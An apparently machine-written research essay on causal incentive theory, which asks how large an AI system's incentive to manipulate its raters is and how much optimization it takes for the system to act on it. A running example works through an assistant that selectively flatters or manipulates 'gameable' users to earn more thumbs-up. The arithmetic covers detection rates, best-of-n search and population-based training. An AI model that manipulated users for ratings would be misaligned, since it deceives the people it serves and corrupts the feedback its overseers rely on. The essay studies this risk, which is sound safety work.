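# Whether small incentives matter for capable optimizers

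## Incentives in causal diagrams, and why their size is left out

Designers of machine-learning systems can seldom measure directly what they want, so they train the system to maximize something they can count. A company may want its chat assistant to help people, but score it on how often users press a thumbs-up button. The designers of a news feed may want to show people posts that suit their interests, but score the feed on clicks. The countable quantity is the *proxy objective*. It only approximates the *true objective*, which is what the designers or users want. The two usually agree, since helpful answers tend to earn a thumbs-up, but they diverge when the system can raise its score without serving the true objective any better.

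A system can raise its proxy score by influencing the people who provide the feedback. An assistant that flatters a user, or plays down a mistake in its earlier answer, may get a thumbs-up that the user would have withheld if they had understood the situation better. *Manipulation* here means raising the score by changing people's beliefs, moods or feedback in ways they would not endorse. A system has an *incentive* if it could raise its proxy score by influencing some variable, such as a user's mood, even if it never does so. Many incentives to manipulate look tiny, worth perhaps a few extra thumbs-up in a very large number of conversations. Whether these tiny incentives matter once a system is very good at finding high-scoring behaviour is disputed, and the most developed formal theory of incentives does not settle the question because it leaves out their size.

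### The recommender as a diagram

That theory borrows influence diagrams from decision analysis, where analysts drew them to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do when training pushes it towards a given objective.

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph whose arrows show causal influence and never form a loop. A decision node represents what the system chooses, a utility node represents the quantity it maximizes, and the remaining nodes represent everything else relevant in the environment. An arrow into a decision node marks information the system has when it chooses. The theory covers one decision at a time, but that decision can be the choice of a policy, a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation.

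The standard example is a content recommender that picks posts for a user and whose utility is clicks. Its designers are happy for it to learn what the user likes, but they do not want it to use polarising posts to turn the user into someone who clicks more predictably. In the diagram, the user's original opinions feed the system's model of those opinions, and the model informs the choice of posts. The posts then affect clicks by two routes. The first is a direct arrow from posts to clicks, because people click on what appeals to them. The designers worry only about the second, in which posts change the user's opinions and the changed opinions affect what the user clicks.

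So far the diagram contains no numbers. To calculate anything, one has to add functions and probabilities that specify how far a given post shifts opinion and how many clicks a shifted opinion brings. Every policy then has an expected number of clicks, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected number.

### The instrumental control incentive

In an older concept, a variable has value of control if the system would score higher by being able to set it at will. This is too broad for predicting behaviour because it includes variables the system cannot influence. The recommender would gain from choosing the user's original opinions, but its posts cannot change them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent resigning immediately, even when it cannot cause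 this.

An *instrumental control incentive* is narrower. It is an incentive to influence a variable because doing so changes the system's utility, and it exists only for variables that the decision can affect. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group in 2023, explain it with a thought experiment in which the system has two copies of its decision. One copy acts on the world only through the variable in question, and the other has all the remaining effects. For the recommender, the first copy of the posts only shapes the user's opinions, while the second is what the user sees and clicks on. If swapping the first copy for a different set of posts changes the expected number of clicks, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

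The formula in *Agent Incentives*, in slightly lighter notation, puts this as an inequality. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$E[\,U_{X_d}\mid o\,]\;\neq\;E[\,U\mid o\,].$$

Here $E$ is the expected value when the system follows $\pi^*$, $U$ is total utility, and $o$ is what the system observes before it decides. $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would have taken had the decision been $d$. The right-hand side is the expected score of an optimal system. The left-hand side is the expected score it would get if everything stayed the same except that $X$ behaved as though the system had chosen $d$. In the 2020 version of the definition, Carey and colleagues state explicitly that a single alternative decision $d$ is enough. Side effects do not count, so if the posts also keep the user up late and this does not affect clicks, both sides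 are equal and there is no incentive on the user's bedtime.

Nobody needs to evaluate the formula to apply the theory, because Everitt and colleagues prove that a look at the graph will do. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path, following the arrows, from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. In the recommender's diagram two variables pass: clicks, trivially, and the user's influenced opinions. The paper offers one reason why that might matter in practice, which is that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so that posts that stir strong feeling raise the click rate. (A change of objective that cuts the path removes the incentive with it.)

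### What a positive result establishes

In that theorem, "admits" means that at least one way of filling in the numbers yields an incentive. If there is no path, no choice of numbers can produce one, because either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the score. A negative result is therefore as reliable as the diagram. A positive result is much weaker, because a single example is enough, and the proof by Carey and colleagues uses a very simple one. They let every variable be 0 or 1, make each variable along the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the optimal decision is 1, and the incentive exists because switching to 0 drops the score from 1 to 0. This proves the theorem, but it is not evidence of how strongly real posts affect real opinions.

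To see what the inequality captures and what it leaves out, suppose the recommender must choose between a political and an apolitical post. On direct appeal alone, the apolitical post gets 10 clicks and the political one gets 9. The political post also stirs up the user's opinions, which adds some number of clicks to whichever post is shown.

| Clicks added by stirred opinions | Political post | Apolitical post | Optimal choice | Score of the optimal post if opinions were as the other post would leave them | Instrumental control incentive on opinions? |
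|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 10 | political | 9 | yes |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | apolitical | 10.5 | yes |
| 0.001 | 9.001 | 10 | apolitical | 10.001 | yes |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | apolitical | 10 | no |

The incentive is present in the first three rows, but the optimal system stirs up the user's opinions only in the first. In the next two, stirred-up opinions would raise its score, but it would have to show the less appealing post to get them, so it leaves the user's opinions alone. The presence of an instrumental control incentive therefore doesn't determine what even a perfect optimizer does. That also depends on how much the influence adds to the score and how much score the system must give up to exert it.

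### Why size is missing, and whether anyone has supplied it

In the conclusion of the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues call its exclusive focus on causal structure both a strength and a weakness. It allows one to reason about a system's incentives without knowing the quantitative relations between the variables. Designers seldom know those relations, but the structure often follows from how they built the system. However, Everitt and colleagues write that the results "will not help with subtler comparisons", such as the relative strength of different incentives.

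Two years later, in a 2023 article, Everitt and colleagues still left the question of how to quantify an agent's degree of influence to future work. They acknowledged a similar limit for a related concept, the response incentive, which concerns the changes in the world that an optimal decision would react to. Here too, graphical analysis can only distinguish some incentive from none.

Causal influence diagrams remain in use, but no general measure of incentive strength seems to have come out of this line of work since. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method against multi-step reward hacking, uses the path test in its original way, to sort variables into those with a control incentive and those without. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from the current step onwards, while an agent trained by the proposed method has one only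 on those of the current step. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also states its problem in causal influence diagrams, with the same three kinds of node. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) comes closest to an exception, describing a way to modify incentive structures until they meet "qualitative and quantitative specifications". Its intended application is mechanism design, in which someone sets the rules of a game so that the players behave as desired, and this is a different task from building a scale to compare incentives.

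The formalism can also handle magnitudes. Once the numbers are specified, both sides of the inequality are ordinary expected scores, and one can be subtracted from the other. The theory is deliberately limited to the inequality because only the inequality can be read off a graph.

### Why presence alone says so little

Incentives are probably not rare where a graph permits them, so finding one is less informative than it would be if they were. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the theory, notes that its graphical criteria can overestimate, because not every set of probabilities produces an incentive where the graph allows one. But it cites a result that Christopher Meek proved in 1995 about ordinary causal graphs. Where a graph allows two variables to depend on each other, almost every assignment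 of probabilities makes them dependent. The exceptions require effects that cancel exactly, which has no chance of happening if the probabilities are drawn at random. The paper says Meek's result "could likely be adapted" to incentives.

That suggestion is made without proof. It also concerned two older concepts, the value of observing a variable and the value of setting it, and it looks too optimistic for observation. Information has value only if it would change the decision. If one option wins by a wide margin whatever the information turns out to be, the information is worthless even when the numbers shift a little, so a value of zero doesn't depend on an exact coincidence. The suggestion is easier to accept for the instrumental control incentive, because the definition requires only that two averages differ. In the table, the incentive disappears when stirred opinions add exactly nothing.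 It would also disappear if stirring gained a click from half the users and lost a click from the other half, but it would return if the halves were slightly unequal.

If a path in the diagram almost always implies an incentive, then whoever draws the arrows from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks has nearly settled the result before running the test. The same is true of the assistant that collects thumbs-up. Its replies affect users' moods and moods affect ratings, so it almost certainly has an incentive to influence mood. The test would give the same result whether mood decided half of all ratings or one in ten million. Nearly any system whose score comes from the people it talks to will test positive, so the presence of an incentive alone is a poor guide to which systems deserve concern.

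### The assumption of perfect rationality

There is, however, a familiar argument for ignoring size, which starts from the fact that every definition above refers to optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that this amounts to assuming perfect rationality, which is almost always unrealistic. They defended the assumption on the ground that rational behaviour is an important limit point of increasing intelligence, so a description of the perfect optimizer gives a clue to what a real system tends towards, and presumably a better clue as systems improve. Carey and colleagues similarly assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals.

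At that limit, an optimal policy chooses the option with the highest expected score, however small its lead. If two replies are equally helpful but one flatters the user into a thumbs-up one time in a million, the flattering reply has the higher expected score, and a perfect optimizer for thumbs-up gives it every time. The size of an incentive still affects which option has the highest expected score, as the middle rows of the table show. A result about the limit doesn't establish how closely an actual system approximates an optimal policy.

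The dispute is over what happens when an assistant can gain only a little by manipulating the people who rate it. One view is that the small gain offers no protection, because a strong optimizer will take even a tiny gain wherever manipulation takes little effort. The other is that a small gain keeps the risk small, because a system that stands to gain almost nothing from manipulation will do little of it, or little harm by it.

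## How to measure the size of an incentive

The size of an incentive can be measured as the best score the system can get by using its influence, minus the best score it can get without it. This measure is simpler and works better than two from work on influence diagrams, the value of control and the indirect effect of a decision, which are both poor guides to what an optimal system does.

### Control, indirect effects and gains

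The *value of control* comes from decision analysis. Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, define it as the most a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. For a variable $X$ it is

$$\max_{\pi,\,g}E[\,U_g\,]\;-\;\max_{\pi}E[\,U\,],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's policy and $g$ is the rule by which the wizard sets $X$, replacing whatever determines $X$ in the ordinary course of things. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a doctoral thesis, illustrates it with a coin. A player wins one point for guessing how a fair coin landed, so a blind guess earns half a point on average. If the player could have the coin land heads every time, they would always win the point, and control of the coin is therefore worth 0.5.

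The wizard's rule can make $X$ depend on other variables. Shachter and Heckerman also consider a cruder intervention that fixes $X$ at a single value, and they call its worth the value of do. The value of do never exceeds the value of control, since fixing $X$ is one of the rules the wizard could choose, and it can be much lower. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that uses a step counter to recommend how many calories to eat. Making the counter more accurate could be worth a good deal, but freezing the count at some number is worth nothing, because it then carries no information about how active the user was.

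The value of control is a flawed measure of incentive size because it covers variables the system cannot influence. A less obvious flaw is that it measures what the system would gain from *additional* control, so it can fall as the system gets better at influencing the variable by itself.

The *indirect effect* is zero for variables the system cannot influence. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, proposed a way to isolate the effect that one event has on another through a chosen set of paths, without holding the variables on the other paths fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later paper with the same main title, restates the definition for a decision, an outcome and a variable in between. The decision stays at its baseline, the variable in between moves to the value it would have had under a different decision, and the indirect effect is the resulting change in the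 expected outcome. In the notation of instrumental control incentives, this is

$$E[\,U_{X_d}\mid o\,]\;-\;E[\,U\mid o\,].$$

These are the two sides of the inequality that defines such an incentive, and Everitt and colleagues identify the incentive with a natural indirect effect in Pearl's sense. The difference between the two sides therefore looks like the natural measure of the incentive's size.

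The content recommender shows why it isn't. As before, the apolitical post gets 10 clicks from direct appeal, and the political post gets 9, plus any clicks added by stirring up opinions. The "gain" column below is the score of the best option that stirs opinions minus that of the best option that doesn't.

| Clicks added by stirred opinions | Value of control | Indirect effect (absolute size) | Gain | Optimal post |
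|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | political |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | political |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | apolitical |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.999 | apolitical |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | apolitical |

Only the gain changes sign where the optimal post changes. The indirect effect counts the clicks that stirred opinions bring in but ignores the click the system gives up by showing a less appealing post. The value of control is the same in the first two rows, although stirring opinions gains many more clicks in the first. This is because the system stirs opinions in both rows, so a wizard could add only the one click the system gives up to do so.

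Carey draws a related distinction between an instrumental control incentive, which requires only a nonzero effect, and intent. One form of intent requires that the optimal policy would do no better than the alternative policy if it lost its influence on the variable. The political post meets this condition in the first two rows, since without the stirring it would get 9 clicks and the other post would get 10. Like the gain, this kind of intent depends on how well the system could do by other means.

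The gain is also easier to measure than the indirect effect. It is the difference between two policies' scores, so a company that has found both policies can test each on a random half of its users and compare the results. The indirect effect depends on a case that never occurs, in which a user sees one post but holds the opinions another post would have produced. Pearl establishes conditions under which researchers can still infer such effects from data. But *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reports that experiments cannot identify the path-specific effects its method needs once those effects extend beyond a single time step.

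From here on, *incentive size* means the gain. If the size is negative, exerting the influence lowers the score overall, so a perfect optimizer doesn't exert it.

The size of the incentive also depends on what counts as doing without the influence. The table removes every option that changes opinions. Another method keeps all the options but calculates each score as if opinions were what they would have been under some default action. Farquhar and colleagues train systems on this second kind of score so that a system has no incentive to influence the variables they want to protect.

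The two methods give different results when an option is also attractive for other reasons. Suppose the political post had a direct appeal of 10.5 clicks and stirring up opinions added 2, for a total of 12.5. The best option that leaves opinions alone gets 10, so the first method gives a gain of 2.5. With opinions held at their default, the political post still gets 10.5, so the second method gives a gain of 2. The extra half click in the first figure comes from the post's direct appeal. A system trained on the score with opinions held at their default would still show the political post and stir up opinions as a side effect, a possibility Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Carey has a separate concept for this, the impact incentive, which concerns how far optimal policies move a variable from where a baseline policy would have left it, whatever the reason. The first method is simpler,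 and it is adequate where manipulative options have no advantage except the extra score from manipulation.

### The assistant and its gameable users

In this example, an assistant can give either an honest or a manipulative answer in each conversation, and its score is the share of conversations that end with a thumbs-up. Ordinary users, who make up 98% of all users, approve of honest answers 70% of the time and manipulative ones 30% of the time, perhaps because they notice flattery and dislike it. The other 2% are *gameable*, meaning they give better feedback when manipulated. They approve of honest answers 50% of the time and manipulative ones 90% of the time. These approval rates are illustrative, but 2% is also the share of gameable users in an experiment that trained language models on user feedback.

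| Policy | From ordinary users | From gameable users | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686 | 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.010 | 0.696 |
| Manipulate everyone | 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.294 | 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 | 0.312 |
| Manipulate only gameable users | 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686 | 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 | 0.704 |

Indiscriminate manipulation greatly lowers the score. Selective manipulation scores 0.008 higher than honesty, or eight extra thumbs-up per thousand conversations, and that difference is the size of the incentive. Measuring the value of hypothetical full control over the ratings would give a much larger number. Turning every rating into a thumbs-up would add 0.296 to the best score in the table, which is 37 times as much as the assistant can gain by manipulating people.

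But 0.008 is an average over all conversations, and in most of them the assistant has nothing to gain from manipulation. With a gameable user, a manipulative answer raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 0.50 to 0.90, so the incentive in that conversation is 0.40. With an ordinary user it is −0.40. Conversations with gameable users make up 2% of the total, so the average incentive of the selective policy is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008. If only one user in a million were gameable, the average would drop to 0.0000004, but the incentive with that user would still be 0.40.

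The definition of an instrumental control incentive is conditional on what the system observes before it decides, so the incentive can differ between users. A company that compares total thumbs-up under two policies will find a difference of 0.008. But for an assistant that can see what kind of user it is talking to and works out the best reply to that user, the difference is either 0.40 or −0.40, depending on whether the user is gameable.

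The average incentive would also be 0.008 if manipulation raised every user's chance of approving from 0.696 to 0.704, but then no single conversation would have a larger incentive than that. Calling an incentive small is therefore ambiguous, because it may be weak everywhere, or strong in a few cases and absent or negative in the rest.

### Small compared with what

Utility also has no natural unit. If one adds 100 to every score, or multiplies every score by 1,000, an optimal system makes the same choices. Carey relies on the first fact when treating zero as the neutral level of human utility, noting that any utility function can be shifted so that zero represents the level required. An incentive is a difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, but multiplying both by 1,000 turns an incentive of 0.008 into one of 8.

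Shachter and Heckerman can express the value of control as a price because their decision maker pays for it. They still have to assume that the decision maker either adds up all the values at stake or applies an exponential utility function to the total, so that the right price is the difference between the value of the situation with the wizard and without. A machine-learning system usually has no such prices. Thumbs-up can be counted, but the count alone doesn't show whether 0.008 of a thumbs-up per conversation is a lot.

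Ratios stay the same when the score is rescaled, so an incentive can be small relative to something else measured in the same score, such as the effort needed to act on it. Suppose the extra effort of each manipulative reply subtracts 0.01 of a thumbs-up. The gain of 0.40 from manipulating a gameable user is forty times that, so the assistant does best to manipulate whenever it meets one. But if it has to profile every user to find out who is gameable, it loses 0.01 in *every* conversation for an average gain of 0.008, and honesty is the better policy.

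One can also compare the incentive with the differences in score among the system's other options. If the assistant could raise its score from 0.696 to 0.746 by explaining things more clearly, that gain would be about six times the gain from manipulation. If its honest styles differ by only 0.0005, manipulation is the biggest improvement available. Unlike a downside of manipulation, a larger gain elsewhere doesn't cancel the incentive unless the system has to choose between the two. For example, an assistant can explain things clearly to ordinary users and still manipulate the gameable ones.

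Another way to measure an incentive is to compare it with the noise in the feedback. Each rating is either a thumbs-up or not, so observed scores vary by chance. With 1,000 conversations under the honest policy and 1,000 under the selective one, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 0.02, which could easily hide the true difference of 0.008. If all of those conversations were with gameable users, the standard error would be about the same, but the true difference would be 0.40, about 20 times as large as the standard error.

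### How capability changes the incentive

The selective policy works only if the assistant knows which users are gameable. In decision analysis, the value of information is the best expected score with an observation minus the best without it. An assistant that cannot tell its users apart scores highest, at 0.696, by being honest with everyone, while one that can tell them apart perfectly gets 0.704. The difference of 0.008 is the value of knowing which users are gameable, and in this example it is also the whole incentive to manipulate.

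Real knowledge of this kind would be imperfect. Suppose the assistant flags the users it takes to be gameable and manipulates only those. Let $t$ be its true-positive rate, the share of gameable users it flags, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of ordinary users it flags by mistake. Each correct flag gains 0.40 and each mistaken one loses 0.40, so

$$\text{incentive size}=0.40\,(0.02\,t-0.98\,f)=0.008\,t-0.392\,f.$$

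Manipulating the flagged users produces a net gain only if $0.02t$ exceeds $0.98f$, which means $f$ must be below $t/49$, or about 2% of $t$. The condition is strict because ordinary users outnumber gameable ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of mistakes among them produces many mistakes.

| True-positive rate $t$ | False-positive rate $f$ | Share of flagged users who are gameable | Incentive size |
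|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | −0.3840 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 16% | −0.0320 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 48% | −0.0006 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 65% | +0.0033 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | +0.0080 |

The assistant in the second row classifies nine users in ten correctly. If it manipulated every user it flagged, it would still lose four times as much score as perfect flagging could gain, because most of those users are ordinary. If gains and losses are the same size, half of the flagged users must be gameable for manipulation to break even.

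The incentive turns positive between the third row and the fourth, although the assistant has the same objective and the same users in both. Only its *capability* has changed, meaning which options a system can find and carry out, and how well it predicts their results. Capability affects how fully a system exploits a given incentive, and it also helps determine whether there is a positive incentive to exploit and how large it is.

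Carey gives an example with the same structure, in which a system sets the two digits of a combination lock in turn. It scores 1 if both digits are 9, which opens the lock, and 0 otherwise. If the system has set the first digit to 9, it has an incentive to get the second right, but if it has set the first to 8, the second can't affect its score and it has no such incentive. Getting the first digit right creates the incentive to get the second right, much as skill at recognising gameable users creates the incentive to manipulate them.

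Besides recognising users more accurately, a more capable assistant might manipulate more subtly, so that ordinary users object less when it targets them by mistake. If they approved of manipulative answers 60% of the time instead of 30%, the assistant would lose only 0.10 per mistaken flag, and manipulation would still raise its score as long as $f$ stayed below about 8% of $t$. If they noticed nothing and approved 70% of the time, the assistant could manipulate everyone and score 0.704 without having to tell users apart.

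Greater capability can also shrink the incentive. If the assistant's honest answers improved until gameable users approved of 80% of them, while ordinary users' ratings stayed the same, a manipulative answer would gain only 0.10 with a gameable user and 0.002 on average. The assistant would then need an even more accurate flag, with $f$ below about 0.5% of $t$. If gameable users approved of 90% of honest answers, manipulation would gain nothing.

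The arithmetic doesn't determine which of these changes will come first or go furthest. A company that measured the incentive at −0.032 for its current assistant would have little reason to assume it will still be negative for the next one.

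## How much optimization it takes to act on a small incentive

An incentive can be positive and still have no effect on what a system does. The assistant in the running example could score 0.008 higher by manipulating its gameable users, but it will only do so if its training, or the way it picks its answers, favours manipulative answers. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly training or search favours higher-scoring behaviour.

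### Pressure and capability

Pressure is easy to confuse with capability because more training usually increases both. An assistant trained only to imitate careful human advisers may have read enough to recognise users who fall for flattery and to flatter them, but nothing pushes it to use that capability because its developers never train it on thumbs-up. If developers do train an assistant on thumbs-up but it lacks the capability to tell its users apart, it will still end up honest, however long they train it, because being honest with everyone scores best.

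Researchers often vary capability and optimization pressure together. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses four stand-ins for an agent's optimization power: model size, number of training steps, how precisely the agent can act and how well it can observe. Only the number of training steps mainly reflects pressure, and the rest are closer to capability.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two more cleanly. They add a bonus for random behaviour, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the system's score and define optimization pressure as $e^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is very large, the pressure is close to 0 and the system acts almost at random. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, the pressure approaches 1 and the system always takes a best option. In one variant, the system has the exact value of every action throughout,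 and the pressure determines only how consistently it picks the better ones. At low pressure, it can choose an answer that scores 0.008 higher than another barely more often, despite having the exact values of both.

### Learning from noisy ratings

A system that learns from feedback can't observe the size of an incentive directly, so it must infer from individual ratings which behaviour scores higher. Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and wants to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, point out that the two-armed case also models A/B testing, in which a company shows each user one of two versions of a web page and compares the responses.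 For the assistant, the two arms are the honest policy and the policy of manipulating only gameable users.

The standard error of an average of $n$ ratings shrinks with the square root of $n$, so it takes four times as many ratings to halve the error. If each policy gets $n$ conversations, and a single rating has variance $v_1$ under one policy and $v_2$ under the other, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{(v_1+v_2)/n}$. For the true gap $\Delta$ to be twice that, one needs

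$$n=\frac{4\,(v_1+v_2)}{\Delta^2}$$

conversations per policy. A rating that is positive with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so for scores of 0.696 and 0.704 the two variances add up to 0.42. With a gap of 0.008, $n$ is about 26,000. In a sample of that size the manipulative policy comes out ahead about 98% of the time.

Cleverer sampling doesn't get rid of the square. Kaufmann and colleagues consider two arms whose results follow normal distributions with the same known variance $\sigma^2$. To find the better arm with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, without knowing the averages in advance, even the best algorithm needs roughly

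$$\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples in total when $\delta$ is small. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison with a smaller gap. By this formula, cutting the risk of error from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400 doubles the number of samples, while halving the gap quadruples it.

If there are more than two arms, every inferior arm adds the inverse square of its gap to the number of samples needed, so the arms closest to the best one account for most of the samples. Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, recently established how many more samples it takes to discover how large the gaps are. This additional number is the same sum of inverse squares multiplied by a factor that depends on how widely the gaps are spread over different orders of magnitude.

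The gap of 0.40 among gameable users is much easier to detect through the noise than the overall incentive of 0.008. Their ratings have variances of 0.25 under honesty and 0.09 under manipulation, so the formula gives 8.5, or about nine gameable users per policy, though the approximation is rough for so few people. The assistant meets that many in roughly 430 conversations per policy, about a sixtieth of the 26,000 it would need if it compared only overall scores.

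Most of that reduction comes from how rare the gameable users are. Looking only at them makes the gap 50 times as large, so the assistant needs about 2,500 times fewer relevant conversations. Only one conversation in 50 is relevant, so the total number needed falls by a factor of about 50, and the lower variance reduces it a little further. The reduction is larger when gameable users are rarer. If only one user in a million were gameable, an assistant would need about ten trillion conversations per policy to learn the incentive from overall scores. If it could recognise those users, it would need only 8.5 million, which a widely used assistant could plausibly reach.

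An assistant can learn to manipulate gameable users even if it recognizes them imperfectly. If it flags 90% of gameable users and 1% of ordinary ones, manipulating those it flags gains it only 0.0033 per conversation, averaged over all users. Learning this from the overall average would take over 150,000 conversations per policy. Among flagged users, the gain is about 0.12, which the assistant can learn from about 4,700 conversations per policy, including about 130 with flagged users.

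An incentive can still have an effect below any of these numbers. With 1,000 conversations per policy, the manipulative policy already comes out ahead about 65% of the time, even judged only by overall scores. Training that adds up the results of many small batches can accumulate these slight advantages, since 26 batches of 1,000 contain as much information as one batch of 26,000. Noise therefore slows a system down but doesn't stop it, unless training ends early or ignores small improvements. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a relaxed version of the problem in which any arm within some tolerance of the best will do. With a tolerance of 0.01, the honest policy is good enough, so the data showing it is slightly worse isn't needed.

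### Searching through candidate answers

A system can also act on an incentive by search, without first learning a manipulative policy. The simplest method is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes $n$ candidate answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) treats $n$ as the setting that controls how hard the system optimizes. The language model's capability determines which answers can appear among the candidates, and a larger $n$ makes the system select more strongly for a high score.

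Suppose one candidate answer in 1,000 is manipulative. A system that writes only one answer will manipulate in 0.1% of conversations. With 100 candidates, the chance that at least one is manipulative is about 10%. With 1,000 it is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. If the scorer is exact and the manipulative answer scores higher than every honest one, the system returns it whenever it is among the candidates, whether its lead is 0.40 or a billionth.

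A noisy scorer behaves differently. Suppose a pool of 1,000 candidates contains one manipulative answer and 999 honest answers that are all equally good, and the scorer makes an independent, normally distributed error on each. The table gives the approximate probability that the system picks the manipulative answer.

| Standard deviation of the scorer's error | Manipulation leads by 0.40 | Manipulation leads by 0.008 |
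|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 1% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The manipulative answer has to outscore 999 honest ones, and the luckiest of those typically gets a score about 3.2 standard deviations too high. A lead of 0.40, as with a gameable user, is large enough to win even when the scorer is fairly inaccurate. If manipulation worked slightly on everyone, the lead would be 0.008, and unless the scorer was very accurate, the chance of picking the manipulative answer would be little better than the 1 in 1,000 of a random pick. With this smaller lead and a scorer error of 0.01, ten times as many candidates would raise the probability of picking a manipulative answer only from 1% to about 1.6%, whereas a scorer ten times as accurate would make it nearly certain.

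(Differences in quality among the honest answers have a similar effect to noise, because manipulation then has to beat the best honest answer in the pool and not just an average one. Unlike noise, they don't go away when the scorer improves.)

A search for high scores also finds the scorer's mistakes, so noise in the scorer isn't a safeguard. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a test in which a quarter of the scorer's training labels were wrong and best-of-n did worse with more than 16 candidates.

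*Optimization Amplifies*, an essay on why strong search calls for precise specifications, gives an example in which more search makes a tiny difference decisive. A search draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. Numbers near 1 have a very slight advantage, since 1 is 0.501 away and 0 is 0.499 away. With ten draws, the number kept is near the top of the range about 51% of the time. With 1,000 draws, this rises to about 93%, and with 10,000 it happens practically always. If 0.499 is changed to 0.501, a search with 10,000 draws almost always returns a number near 0. Someone who had only tried ten draws would have little reason to think that the change mattered.

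Under the conditions that Khalaf and colleagues assume, quality by the true objective can keep rising as the search gets stronger, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value statistics to determine when best-of-n keeps improving and when it goes wrong, and its experiments include datasets of both kinds. If the best honest answers score higher than any manipulative one, a stronger search with an accurate scorer finds the honest answers.

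### Incentives hidden from the learner

In the cases so far, the system could detect the gain from manipulation if it had enough data or enough candidates. Some training methods prevent the learner from detecting it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can improve their performance by changing the people or data they encounter later. A news recommender, for instance, could predict clicks more accurately by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

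"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would come to show that behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if it does so. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. For example, if a recommender learns only from whether it predicted the current click correctly, its training signal doesn't reflect how today's article affects who comes back tomorrow, so it behaves as if it had nothing to gain from driving users away.

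Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to find out which training methods keep such incentives hidden. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns it half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to care only about the current round, so the desired behaviour is to defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances, which is the kind of influence the test is meant to detect.

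The other test is a prediction task with two random quantities that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. If the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next step, so the system can reduce its later errors by making a worse prediction now.

Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests, almost never acting on the hidden incentives. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners were still optimized only for present performance, measured the same way, but they often failed the tests, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. A learner that happened to cooperate in the previous round now had better conditions, so it scored well and the procedure copied it. Larger populations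 made such outliers more likely, much as a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a manipulative answer.

Even a method without this outer layer of selection could fail. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, again using only the current reward. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. It tended to repeat its previous move, so cooperation coincided with good conditions, and its value estimates wrongly credited those conditions to the current move. These failures also required a special starting point. Without it, the agent always learned to defect.

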